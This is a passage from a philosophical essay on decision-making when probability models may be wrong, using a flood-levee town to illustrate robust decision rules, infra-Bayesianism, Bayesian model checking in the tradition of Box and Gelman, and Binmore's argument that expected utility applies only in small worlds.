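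This differs from raising the flood probability to 5.3%. Suppose L is 100 and the town faces a lottery in which exactly two of a hundred tickets lose that amount. The town has no model to doubt, so it values the lottery at −2 and prefers it to a certain loss of 3. It therefore accepts a known 2% chance of losing 100 units but pays to avoid a 2% chance that comes from a doubtful model. People who choose urn A in Ellsberg's puzzle make a similar distinction.

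### What the town thinks and what it does

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive their rule from axioms about two rankings of acts. The *mental preference* represents what a person thinks of the acts, and it may leave some pairs unranked. The *behavioural preference* represents what the person does, and it has to rank every pair because the person must choose something.

A person mentally prefers one act to another only if the first does at least as well on every structured model, after the adjustment for misspecification. Suppose the town now has both models and L is 200. Not building is worth −2.58 on model 1 and −7.64 on model 2, while building is worth −3 on both. Building is worse on model 1 and better on model 2, so the town mentally prefers neither. If L were 100, not building would be worth −3.38 and −9.81, and the town would mentally prefer to build.

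Two axioms connect the rankings. *Consistency* requires people to follow their mental preference when they have one. *Caution* requires them to choose a certain consequence over an uncertain act unless they mentally rank the uncertain act at least as high. In the town's table, building has a certain consequence of −3, so the town should also build when L is 200. The formula uses the worst structured model because of caution.

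A town that finds this too pessimistic can drop the caution axiom. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that it can then combine the adjusted values in other ways, such as averaging them. If it averages them and L is 200, building is the better choice when model 2's weight is above about 8%, compared with 25% in ordinary model averaging. The town still allows for errors in each model but no longer assumes that the worst one is right.

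Another important axiom is a weakened form of *independence*. In expected utility theory, if you prefer f to g, you also prefer a coin toss between f and some third act to a coin toss between g and that act. Suppose the national government offers to toss a fair coin at the end of the year and cover all the town's losses if it lands heads. This halves the stakes. In terms of expected utility, the values of −2 and −3 become −1 and −1.5, so their order can't change. But in the cautious rule with model 1 and L at 100, not building is now worth

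−100 ln(0.98 + 0.02 e^0.5) = −1.29,

which is better than −1.5. The town should build without the government's offer but not with it.

The weakened axiom allows this reversal. It requires only that the town's ranking stay the same if the government changes what it guarantees on heads, say from no loss to a gain of 10 units. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a stronger axiom, which also prevents the size of the stakes from affecting the ranking, reduces the rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler's, in which the decision maker fully trusts the set Q. So anyone who wants to guard against misspecification in this way must let the stakes affect the choice. That seems defensible to me, since relying on a doubtful model does less harm when less is at stake, but a critic could equally see it as a reason to reject the rule.

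### Choosing L and choosing the list

The town still needs a value for L, and it is hard to see what would justify choosing 100. L doesn't measure trust alone, because it is in units of utility. If the town multiplied all the figures in its table by ten, it would also have to multiply L by ten to keep its choices the same. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, show how to scale parameters like L so that they keep their effect in a limiting version of an economy. This helps economists calibrate such parameters, but it doesn't determine how much the town should distrust model 1.

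Another version of the rule measures the distance between distributions by squared differences instead of relative entropy. An act's value is then its expected utility minus its variance divided by 2L, as long as the variance isn't so large that improving a consequence could lower the act's value. Not building has a variance of 196 on model 1, so with L at 100 it is worth −2.98 and the town should not build. The two measures nearly agree for small departures from a model, but here they lead to opposite choices.

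A defender can reply that prior probabilities are arbitrary too, but data gradually reduce the influence of a prior, while nothing in the rule changes L as evidence comes in. A better reply is that the town can use the rule without settling on a value of L. It can calculate that the best choice changes at L = 128, where the opponent picks a flood probability of 4.3%, and ask whether an error of that size is worth guarding against. That question is more concrete than how much to trust model 1, although the answer is still a judgment about the river.

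Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take Q, such as a government's list of climate models, as "a datum of the decision problem". Their rule therefore doesn't help the town decide whether to list model 1, model 2 or both, though the choice can change whether it should build. With L at 200, the town should build if it lists both models but not if it lists only model 1.

In the main version of the rule, the safety belt also fails to protect against events that every structured model rules out, because the penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives such an event positive probability. If the town added a column for groundwater floods but both of its models gave them zero probability, these floods would not affect its choice, however low L was. Lowering L makes the town more cautious only about dangers that at least one of its models allows for.

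### A neighbourhood around a model

Watson and Holmes replace the penalty with a limit. They consider every distribution whose relative entropy from the original model is at most C, and find the worst expected loss among these. They get the worst distribution by multiplying each state's original probability by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss in that state and η is a number that increases with C, and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. This shifts probability toward states with higher losses. The opponent in the penalty version changes the probabilities in the same way.

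They use relative entropy rather than another measure from the same broad family because it is the only one for which a person gets the same worst-case distribution from analysing the data in two batches as from analysing them all at once.

C is easier to interpret than L. The town should build if the neighbourhood around model 1 includes flood probabilities above 3%, which it does if C is more than about 0.0022. If the true probability were 3%, each year of records would add 0.0022, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 3% over 2%. Fifty years of records would therefore multiply those odds by only about 1.1. A smaller neighbourhood would exclude a possibility that the town's records can hardly distinguish from model 1. This suggests that a town relying on model 1 should not be confident in its decision to leave the river alone.

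This calibration still needs a cut-off. The town could include every flood probability that fifty years of records would favour over 2% by a factor of less than ten, which would extend the neighbourhood to about 7.5%. Someone else might choose a factor of three. The town should build in either case, but a closer decision could depend on the cut-off. Watson and Holmes suggest several ways to choose C, such as checking whether nearly all the probability has moved to a few extreme cases, but say the choice "remains an open problem".

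Watson and Holmes illustrate their methods with a fictitious decision about funding a vaccine, using a model with 28 uncertain parameters. Under the model, doing nothing has a slightly lower expected loss than vaccination, but its losses vary more. Vaccination becomes the better choice when they consider the worst case within even a very small neighbourhood of the model, because that calculation puts more weight on the largest losses. When they instead alter the model at random in all directions, vaccination is no more likely than doing nothing to come out best. They conclude that whether to trust the model depends on the context.

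They also apply worst-case analysis to a model of breast cancer screening. Of 32 schedules, the best under the original model starts at age 59 and repeats every 15 months. A small change to the model makes it better to start at 55. I think this is the most convincing use of these methods. An analyst can report that a recommendation is fragile and name the alternative, and a doctor can then look for evidence to help choose between them.

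### Doubt that changes with experience

Someone whose model keeps making good predictions should presumably worry less about it. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, builds this into the rule. A person updates the weights on their models by Bayes' rule, adjusts each model's expected utility for misspecification, and averages the results. The strength of the adjustment, which corresponds to 1/L, is

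(1 / ct) × ln(best fit of any alternative / best fit of any listed model).

Here t is the number of observations, c is a positive constant, and "fit" is the probability a distribution gave to the observations so far. The alternatives are a broad class of distributions that includes the listed models and the true one. If a listed model fits as well as any alternative, the logarithm is zero and the person maximizes expected utility. If all the listed models fit badly, the person becomes more cautious.

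In Lanzani's example, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a person considers only two models, one in which the chance of heads is 90% and one in which it is 40%. Each round, they can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1, or stay out and get 0. The 40% model is closer to the truth, so an expected-utility maximizer eventually settles on it and bets on tails, losing an average of 0.2 per round, which is worse than staying out.

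Under Lanzani's rule, the person notices that even their better model fits poorly, and whether they stop betting depends on how sensitive they are to this. The average logarithm settles at 0.081, and the adjusted value of betting on tails is negative when 1/L is above 0.405, so they stop if c is below 0.2. But they don't know that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. To guard against every coin that would make tails a losing bet, they need c below about 0.05.

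This protection can also keep the person out of profitable bets. Suppose c is 0.05 and the coin lands heads only 30% of the time. The 40% model again fits imperfectly, and 1/L settles at 0.43, so the person doesn't bet, even though betting on tails would have earned 0.4 per round. A poor fit shows that a model is wrong, but not whether acting on it is too risky or too cautious.

Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions, a suitable c gives a person two long-run guarantees. Their average result is almost as good as the best they could secure against any outcome, even if all their models are wrong. If one of their models is very nearly right, they do almost as well as someone who knows the truth. Rules that react much more or much less strongly to a poor fit lack at least one of these guarantees in some decision problems. But no single value of c works for every problem, so the town would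 again have to choose a constant.

Behaviour may also never settle. In one application, a central bank follows a conservative policy whose effects its model predicts well. The bank grows confident in the model and adopts a more aggressive policy, whose effects the model predicts badly. The bank then becomes worried about the model and returns to the conservative policy. Lanzani uses this to explain cycles in monetary policy.

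Lanzani sees the rule as fitting Savage's distinction between small and grand worlds. A person uses Bayes' rule inside a simplified world while checking from outside how well the simplification fits the data. But the check can detect only failures that already show up in the data. The town's river flooded in three of the past fifty years, which exactly matches the 6% in model 2. With model 2 on the list, the logarithm is zero and the rule gives the town no reason for extra caution, even if groundwater will flood it for the first time next spring.

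### Hypotheses about part of the world

The rules so far start from complete probability models and allow for errors in them. *Infra-Bayesianism* instead allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes it as a mathematical framework for "non-realizability" in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. A problem is non-realizable if the truth isn't among the agent's hypotheses.

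Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that this is the normal situation for an agent in the physical world, because an exact description of that world would be far too complex for the agent to use. One of their examples is a household robot that can describe its own movements and nearby objects fairly well with ordinary probabilities, but not how people will behave, especially since they may react to what the robot has done before.

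In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe some aspects of the world and leave others open. Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example of a sequence of binary digits in which every other digit is 0. An agent can learn and use this pattern without any theory of the remaining digits. Formally, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which every other digit is 0. The agent values an act by its worst expected result within this set, as if an adversary, called Murphy, were choosing the distribution.

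Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, applied the idea to repeated choices, where each option has its own set of distributions. We can apply it to the town's temporary barrier, which costs 3 units a day, while a flood without it costs 100. Consider three hypotheses:

- The chance of a flood never exceeds 2% on any day. Leaving the barrier down then costs at most 2 units a day on average.
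- The chance never exceeds 6%. The best guarantee comes from putting the barrier up, for 3 units a day.
- The chance could be anything. The barrier again guarantees a cost of 3.

The chance may change from day to day, even in response to what the town does, as long as it stays within the limit. If the first hypothesis is true, so are the other two. Appel and Kosoy show that an agent that learns well for every hypothesis on its list will earn, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee among the true ones. If the chance stays below 2%, the town's costs will approach 2 units a day or less. The agent is therefore pessimistic only about what its true hypotheses don't specify.

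The list still has to contain a true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) state this assumption openly in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, but it is much weaker than assuming that one of the town's exact probabilities is right. The third hypothesis is true however often the river floods, so including it ensures that the list contains a true hypothesis, though the resulting guarantee is weak. The assumption can't cover a consequence that the town has left out, since the agent must know in advance what outcomes there are and how good each one is.

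The calculations can also be hard. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient method for one class of problems, those with linear rewards and constraints. Over T rounds, the method's total shortfall from the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also showed that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for them unless P equals NP.

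### Safe acts and the sure-thing principle

The penalty and the neighbourhood both limit how pessimistic a person can be, which matters because critics often say that worst-case rules are too cautious. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also show that, in the relative-entropy version, a person who can bet on either of two events will still pick the first if every structured model makes it at least as probable as the second, which is a mild kind of trust in the models.

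A more serious problem is that the rules are cautious in whichever direction the table suggests. They favour the levee because the table lists its value as −3 in every state, even though the town has centuries of experience without a levee and none with one. Suppose the town remembers cloudbursts, which have a probability of 8% and do 50 units of damage if there is a levee. With L at 100, building is now worth

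−3 − 100 ln(0.92 + 0.08 e^0.5) = −8.06,

compared with −3.38 for not building on model 1. The cautious choice is now to leave the river alone. A new and untested act can look safe merely because nobody has listed the ways it could go wrong.

Worst-case rules can also violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, the principle that if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states shouldn't affect which act you prefer. With one structured model, the relative-entropy rule obeys this principle because it ranks the acts in a table exactly as expected utility would if we replaced each utility u with −e^(−u/L). With several models, the principle can fail because changing the shared consequences can change which model is worst.

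An example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows how. You see the result of a fair coin toss and then say "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and you have no probabilities for them:

- In the first, you get 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise.
- In the second, you get 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever you say. If it lands heads, you get 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

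If the coin lands tails, you should clearly say "tails", which earns 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Before the toss, you have to plan what to say if it lands heads. If you plan to say "tails", your expected reward is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so the worst case is 0.5. If you plan to say "heads", it is 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second, so the worst case is 0.25, and planning to say "tails" is better by that measure.

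These two plans differ only if the coin lands heads. By the sure-thing principle, the rewards for tails shouldn't affect your choice between them. But suppose we swap those rewards, so that a toss of tails earns 0.5 in the first environment and 1 in the second. The worst cases are now 0.25 for planning to say "tails" and 0.5 for planning to say "heads", so your preference reverses.

If the coin lands heads and you consider only what can still happen, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The worst case is 0 for both, so you no longer have a reason to follow the plan. In other problems, you might prefer to abandon it, and someone could profit from your change of mind.

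Diffractor and Vanessa's remedy is to remember the expected reward you would have earned if the coin had landed the other way. With the original rewards, this is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding these figures restores the values from before the toss, so you say "tails" as planned. In infra-Bayesianism, updating a hypothesis always includes a term like this.

The remedy makes a person's choices consistent over time, which answers the charge that they could be exploited. It won't satisfy someone who accepts the sure-thing principle, because a person using the remedy still lets a toss of tails that never happened affect what they say after heads. They also need to know in advance what they would have earned in every situation that might have arisen. That is manageable for one coin toss, but for a town planning a century of flood defences it comes close to the complete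 life plan that Savage thought nobody could make.

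## Model checking as a task separate from Bayesian updating

The cautious rules protect the levee town against some errors in its models, but they don't help it find those errors. To find such errors, many applied statisticians fit a model by Bayes' rule and compare its predictions with the data. If the two don't match, they change the model. They regard this comparison as separate from updating, with its own standards.

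### Box's two tasks

George Box gave this view its classic form. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), he divided scientific learning into *estimation* and *criticism*. To estimate is to work out a model's unknown quantities on the assumption that the model is right. To criticize is to ask whether the data discredit the model. The probability of an observation y together with an unknown quantity θ splits into two factors, one for each task:

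P(y, θ) = P(y) P(θ | y).

The first factor is the probability that the model assigned to y in advance, which people use to criticize the model. The second is the posterior, which they use for estimation.

The damp patches on the town's cellar walls show the difference between estimation and criticism. Estimation used the patches to raise the probability of a river flood on model 1 from 2% to 67%. But the model had put the chance of finding any patches at only about 0.3% (10% in the 2% of years with a flood, and 0.1% in the rest), so a critic would doubt the model before relying on the 67%. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, recommend drawing conclusions from the posterior only after checks on the model's predictions have failed to discredit it.

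The 0.3% gives the town a reason to look again, which the 67% does not, but it doesn't show what is wrong. Groundwater may be rising, or damp patches may be more common in ordinary years than the town thought.

Box (1982) held that Bayes' rule completely solves estimation and can also help compare models. But because the rule is always conditional on a model, he thought it couldn't do the most essential part of model criticism, which requires asking how often data like those observed would occur if the model were correct.

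### How a predictive check works

A low probability isn't enough to discredit a model. Any particular sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, so if low probability were enough, every possible result would count against the coin's being fair. A check therefore looks at some feature of the data and asks whether its value is unusual. The best-known version is the *posterior predictive check*, which has four steps:

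1. Fit the model to the data y, which gives a posterior for its unknown quantities.
2. Draw values from the posterior and use them to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one. Do this thousands of times.
3. Choose a feature T, such as the largest value or the number of outliers.
4. Compare T in the real data with T in the simulated data.

If a large T would indicate a poor fit, the *predictive p-value* is

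p = Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y),

where y_rep is a simulated data set. This is the share of simulated data sets that look at least as extreme as the real one. It is not the probability that the model is right.

Gelman (2011), in *Induction and Deduction in Bayesian Data Analysis*, gives a small example with 20 results:

11000001111100000000

The model treats the results as independent, with the same unknown chance θ of a 1 each time, and starts with every value of θ equally likely. After seven 1s and thirteen 0s, the posterior for θ is a Beta(8, 14) distribution, whose mean is about 36%. The feature being checked is the number of switches between 1 and 0. The real sequence has three. The simulated sequences average 8.4, and only about 3% have three or fewer, so the results probably aren't independent.

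Bayes' rule could never reveal this within the model, because the posterior depends only on the numbers of 1s and 0s. A check would also have helped the observer who added "some other bias" to a list of coins. If that observer's 100 tosses had alternated between heads and tails, the check would have shown 99 switches, compared with about 50 expected under the model.

Gelman's other example is a model of elections to the US Congress. Under the fitted model, predictions should miss by more than 20% of the vote in 0.4% of districts. They missed by that much in 2.6% of the contests without an incumbent and 0.8% of those with one.

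### The agent and the scientist

Gelman and Shalizi (2013) give the main philosophical defence of this practice in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. They reject what they call the usual story, in which Bayesians learn by raising and lowering the probabilities of competing models. They argue that everyone in social science agrees that all the models in use are false, and that with enough data one could reject any of them. The purpose of a check is to find out *how* a model fails in order to improve it.

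They borrow the *principal–agent problem* from economics. A principal, such as a company's owner, relies on an agent, such as a manager, who may have different aims and whom the principal can't fully monitor. In the Bayesian version, the principal is a scientist, and the agent is an idealized reasoner, now often software, that the scientist uses. The agent has a fixed set of hypotheses, a prior over them, and Bayes' rule as its only way of learning.

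The agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, but the scientist is not. If all the hypotheses are false, the agent will still tend to settle on the closest one, as Berk's theorem describes, and its calculations won't reveal that the closest is poor. Other theorems show that a Bayesian will almost certainly converge on the truth, but they assume that the truth is among the hypotheses. An agent that lacks the true hypothesis still expects to converge, because it gives zero probability to the data that would prevent this. Gelman and Shalizi conclude that the scientist has to step outside the agent's framework and do what they call "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models".

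Their main example is a study of income and voting in the United States. In the first model, the probability that someone in state s voted Republican was

logit⁻¹(aₛ + bx),

where x is family income in five steps from −2 to 2, and logit⁻¹(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Each state had its own aₛ, so Utah could be more Republican than California, but the income slope b was the same everywhere.

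The researchers plotted the fitted curves against the average survey responses in each state and saw that the curves didn't match the data. They then gave each state its own slope, bₛ. The new model showed that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states, such as Mississippi, than in rich ones, such as Connecticut. They never computed the probability that either model was true. A comparison of posterior probabilities might well have favoured the second model too, but only after somebody had thought of it, and the researchers thought of it because of the graphs.

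The second model didn't fit either when they tried to estimate how different ethnic groups had voted in 2008, so they allowed the relationship between income and voting to be nonlinear. One oddity remained in New York, where voters in the second-lowest income group seemed much keener on John McCain than those in the groups just above and below. The pattern was in the raw survey data, and Gelman and Shalizi say the natural next step would be to look at other surveys.

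A failed check can also change the question people ask. Gelman and a colleague studied what happens when US states redraw their electoral districts. They started with the standard assumption that redrawing shifts the advantage between the parties by a constant amount, but a graph of the data contradicted this. In the model that replaced it, the main effect of redrawing was to reduce the advantage of whichever party had one. Someone using the first model to decide whether to redraw a map would have asked which party stood to gain and missed this effect.

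None of these checks required a rival model. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to physics around 1900, when anomalies such as Mercury's orbit had shown that something was wrong with Newton's theory, although nobody had a replacement yet.

When they have two rival models, they prefer to build a larger model that includes both as special cases, rather than put 40% probability on one and 60% on the other. For example, some political scientists think people vote for the party closest to their own views, and others think people favour parties that lean the same way but more strongly. A larger model can let voters do some of each. The town could likewise allow any flood probability, instead of only 2% and 6%.

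### Can a check be Bayesian?

The psychologist Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that analysts need checks to move beyond their first models, but denies that this step has to be non-Bayesian. He suggests that when an analyst notices a pattern in a graph, the analyst's brain might itself be doing something like Bayesian inference. For example, people see a disc that is lighter at the top as a bump, and the same disc upside down as a dent, apparently because they expect light to come from above. He objects more firmly to p-values, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of feature.

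He supports this with two examples. In the first, he generated 50 data points from a gentle curve with some outliers, and fitted a straight line with normally distributed errors. The curve is visible in the graph. He measured it by subtracting the two middle points' distances above the line from those of the two end points. This check gave a p-value of 0.116, so it wouldn't reject the straight line at the usual 0.05 threshold. He then fitted a larger model that allowed for outliers and included a term in x². The 95% interval for the coefficient of x² was 0.20 to 0.26, well away from zero, so estimating the larger model revealed the curve that the check had missed.

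Kruschke next looked at the larger model, which had generated the data, and searched for anything else that seemed odd. He spotted a slight twist among the outliers and defined a feature to capture it. The p-value was 0.032, so the check would reject the true model. An analyst can steer the result by trying features until one gives a low p-value, or by stopping at the first high one. Kruschke recommends skipping the p-value and, if something looks wrong, writing down a larger model that includes it and estimating that model by Bayes' rule.

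This is good advice and close to what Gelman and Shalizi do, since they also prefer graphs to p-values and would rather expand a model than reject it. But Kruschke added the x² term because he saw a curve. An agent that considered only straight lines would never have added it. If seeing the curve was itself Bayesian inference over a mental library of patterns, then that library is also a model, and nobody has checked it.

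A commenter on Gelman's blog made a related objection, that anyone who calls a model inappropriate must have given it a low probability, at least informally. Gelman replied in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)* that it might be fruitful to view checking as an approximation to Bayesian inference, but that this isn't what he does when he checks a model, because he assigns no probabilities to hypotheses.

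Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, take a position in between. They also reject the usual story, but they want to keep Bayesian confirmation theory, in which evidence supports a hypothesis by raising its probability, as the central method. A humble Bayesian uses this method and also checks her models to see whether her inferences can reasonably support conclusions about the real world. They object to Gelman and Shalizi's account of priors as devices for keeping estimates stable rather than as statements of belief. If a prior isn't a real probability distribution, it is unclear what the posterior means, and a model check relies on data simulated from the posterior. In the example with 20 results, someone who doesn't take the Beta(8, 14) distribution seriously has less reason to be troubled when the simulations disagree with the data.

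Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, largely accept this point. They argue that the more firmly people commit to a model, the more ways there are to refute it, so people who hedge about their priors lose some chances to learn. But unlike Morey and colleagues, they would not keep the relative probabilities of models, because these depend too much on arbitrary details, such as the width of an almost flat prior.

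They imagine programming a computer to do all of data analysis. Estimation would be easy and expanding the model conceivable, but to compare real and simulated data, the program would seem to need a "homunculus", a little person inside it who can see which differences are important. They think Kruschke may be right that such comparisons could be Bayesian, and they would like to see someone automate them. *CriticAL* (2024) describes a system that uses language models to criticize statistical models and predictive p-values to measure how significant each discrepancy is.

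Gelman and Shalizi also admit that, as the philosopher Deborah Mayo had pointed out, they have no rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to count, or what to do about one that is. They write that they are "still struggling with this issue" in their applied work.

Gelman himself had found another gap in 2011. He is happy to use Bayes' rule for an unknown quantity that can take any value, but not for a list of separate models. Yet restricting the quantity to whole numbers turns it into a list, and the conclusions may hardly change. The town's two models raise the same puzzle, since 2% and 6% are rival models but also two values of one quantity. I don't think this undermines Box's division, but it makes the division relative to the possibilities people have listed. They estimate when they compare those possibilities, and criticize when they ask whether the list is adequate.

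### How much a passed check is worth

If a model is correct, an ordinary p-value falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) explains that posterior predictive p-values don't have this property, even with unlimited data. A common complaint is that the analyst uses the same data to fit and test the model. In the example with 20 results, a check on the number of 1s would be nearly useless, because the posterior has already adjusted to the seven in the data. An analyst can avoid this by fitting the model to one part of the data and testing it on another, but this leaves less data for fitting.

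Gelman isn't worried when a check can hardly fail because it tests a feature that the model fits automatically. That is reasonable for someone who wants to describe the data, but such a check shouldn't reassure the town. A model fitted to fifty years of floods will roughly reproduce the number of floods in those years, even if those years were unrepresentative.

Gelman and Shalizi therefore adopt Mayo's idea of *severity*, which holds that passing a check supports a model only if the check would probably have failed had the model been wrong. *Why checking model assumptions using null hypothesis significance* (2018) argues that one also has to consider how plausible the assumptions were beforehand. Suppose a check fails 5% of adequate models and 50% of inadequate ones. If the town initially gave its model an 80% chance of being adequate, a pass raises that to 88%. If it initially gave the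 model a 10% chance, a pass raises that only to 17%. So anyone who wants the probability that a model is adequate still needs a prior.

No single test can detect every way a model might be wrong. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (2026) proves this for models of experiments in which treating one person can affect another, as vaccination does. It therefore recommends that researchers state which errors they care about and design tests for those.

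Some errors leave no trace in the data. *Integrating Diagnostic Checks into Estimation* (2026) points out that data can show only whether they could have come from the model's probability distributions, and can't directly show whether the model is right about the quantity the researcher is interested in. Leaving out the rainwater that a levee might trap is an error of this kind.

### When a misfit matters

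Suppose the clerk notices that the three floods in the record came in successive years. Model 2 has the right number of floods, but it treats the years as independent. Only about 1% of 50-year records simulated from it contain three flood years in a row, so the model fails this check.

Whether the town should care depends on what it is deciding. A permanent levee costs 3 units a year, and the average chance of a flood is still about 6%, so building is still the better choice. But suppose the town could rent a barrier for 3 units, one year at a time. With model 2, it would rent one every year. Going by the record, a flood followed only one of the 46 dry years that could have preceded one, or 2.2%, but followed two of the three flood years. If that pattern is real, the town should rent the barrier only after a flood. (The clustering would matter for the levee too if the town trusts model 2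 only because of this record, since three floods in a row are weaker evidence of a high average than three scattered ones.)

A model's most obvious misfit may not be the one that matters. Watson and Holmes mention a statistician who uses a normal distribution for data that come from an exponential one. Suppose the river's highest level each year, in metres above some mark, is exponential with a mean of 1, and the town uses a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The obvious fault is that the normal distribution gives a 16% chance to negative levels, which never occur. But for a town with a four-metre wall, the important fault is in the upper tail. The true chance that the river tops the wall is 1.8%, while the normal distribution gives 0.14%. Cutting off the negative values would fix the obvious fault but still leave the town's estimate below 0.2%.

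Watson and Holmes observe that statisticians have many tools for detecting misfit but few, if any, established ones for testing whether a decision is sensitive to it. They suggest simulating the losses from each act and plotting them from worst to best, which shows how much the comparison between acts depends on a few extreme cases. *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks* (2016), a comment on their work, supports the idea of testing a model against a particular decision but questions how far their methods extend beyond choices between two acts.

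One can also use expected utility to decide what to check. Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough*, do this for computer models, with a case study from health economics. They divide a model into parts and give each part a *discrepancy*, an unknown error with its own probability distribution. They calculate the expected value of learning these errors and treat it as a rough upper bound on the value of improving the model.

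The town could use this method with model 2. Suppose it has two doubts:

- There is a 20% chance that a levee would trap rainwater, which would lower the value of building by 5 units, from −3 to −8. The expected value of building is then −4. If the town could find out first, it would build only if the drainage was sound, for an expected value of 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−6) = −3.6. Finding out is worth 0.4 units.
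- The damage from a flood might be anywhere between 80 and 120 units, rather than exactly 100. Not building is then worth between −4.8 and −7.2, and building is better throughout. Finding out is worth nothing.

The town should therefore check the drainage rather than the damage figure, even if the damage figure is less accurate.

To this extent, choosing a feature to check does reintroduce expected utility, because a person with limited time should prefer the checks that might change the decision. But the calculation depends on the 20%, which is another unchecked probability, and it can rank only the errors that somebody has listed.

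The check itself is less demanding, because once the town has chosen a feature, it can compare the real data with the simulated data without any utilities or rival model. Gelman concedes that anyone who chooses a feature has at least some implicit alternatives in mind, but a vague sense of what would be interesting doesn't require a model with its own probabilities. Looking at a graph requires even less. The researchers in the voting study could see the unequal slopes without first assigning a probability to them.

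After a check fails, the town has to decide whether to keep the model, change it, or collect more data. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a failed posterior predictive check may offer little guidance on how to build a better model. To choose by expected utility, the town would need to estimate the value of a model that nobody has built yet. Gelman writes that he has to go outside the Bayesian framework at this point, and he relies on judgment about the model's purpose and his resources.

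## The argument that expected utility applies only in small worlds

Gelman steps outside the Bayesian framework because his applied work requires it. Binmore thinks we should expect this from the framework's foundations. In his view, the reasons for obeying Savage's axioms hold only in a small world, and most of the worlds people care about are large. If that is right, the town can't settle its doubts about its models by maximizing expected utility, because those doubts concern the large world outside its table.

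### What the axioms demand

Binmore compares Savage's axioms to Euclid's, which work in a field but not for navigating an ocean, because the Earth is curved. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees, as nearly as anyone can measure, but a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator can have three right angles.

Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another. Binmore imagines a gambler, Alice, who feels lucky at roulette. She might bet as if red had a 60% chance, however often it actually comes up. If all her bets are consistent, she satisfies the axioms as well as someone who bets according to the true frequencies.

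It isn't obvious that consistency should come first. Quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but physicists keep both because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. They would like a single theory without the contradiction, but they won't give up accuracy to get one.

Binmore's explanation of why consistency is nonetheless valuable is the core of his argument. Suppose the town's gut feeling is that the chance of a flood is 2%. It then asks itself what it would think after a wet winter (20%) and after a dry one (1%), and it expects a wet winter with a probability of 20%. These figures don't fit together, since

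0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%.

The town has to change at least one of its figures. A gut feeling deserves more weight when it draws on more evidence, so the town might keep the 20% and the 1% and raise its present figure to 4.8%. It should then build the levee. Binmore calls this process massaging. Savage did something similar when he revised some of his own choices after the economist Maurice Allais pointed out that they were inconsistent.

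Someone who has adjusted their reactions to every possible course of events until they are consistent can work out a single prior from the resulting posteriors. Bayes' rule then only saves them from remembering all the posteriors. This reverses the usual order, in which a person starts with a prior and calculates the posteriors from it.

In a large world, nobody can finish this work. The town can think about wet winters, but not about every discovery anyone might make about its river. When something it never examined turns up, it has no thought-out reaction and would be foolish not to think again. Binmore's example is Newton, whom nobody would blame for failing to consider that speeds near that of light don't simply add together. A person who thinks again may rightly end up with probabilities different from those Bayes' rule would have given. Binmore concludes that such a person is no longer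 bound to follow the axioms.

This is a good argument against treating Bayes' rule as the whole of rational learning, but it is less clear that it confines expected utility to small worlds. The town benefited from examining two kinds of winter, although it hadn't examined everything. Binmore also doesn't object to Bayesian statistics when similar priors have worked well in similar cases, an exception that his argument doesn't explain. A statistician who borrows such a prior hasn't massaged anything, so the prior's record, rather than the smallness of the world, justifies using it.

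### What Savage was calling ridiculous

Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to carry "look before you leap" to extremes, because nobody could plan a whole life in advance. Binmore quotes these words when he says that Savage restricted expected utility to small worlds, but Savage didn't claim that the theory would mislead someone who could make such a plan.

Binmore's reading is still a reasonable inference. Savage said that people should apply the principle in worlds small enough for it, and he wrote that he mainly used his postulates "to police my own decisions for consistency". If he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and he found it easy to reverse one of the three. But the procedure of massaging posteriors into a prior is Binmore's reconstruction, and he presents it as such.

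Savage also had larger ambitions for the theory than the two phrases suggest. In his preface to the second edition, he called personal probability "a good key, and the best yet known" to all our valid ideas about applying probability. Gigerenzer (2024) writes in *The rationality wars* that Savage dismissed the idea that his theory is a universal norm. That is true for complete life plans, but Savage doesn't seem to have ruled out using the theory in any whole area of life.

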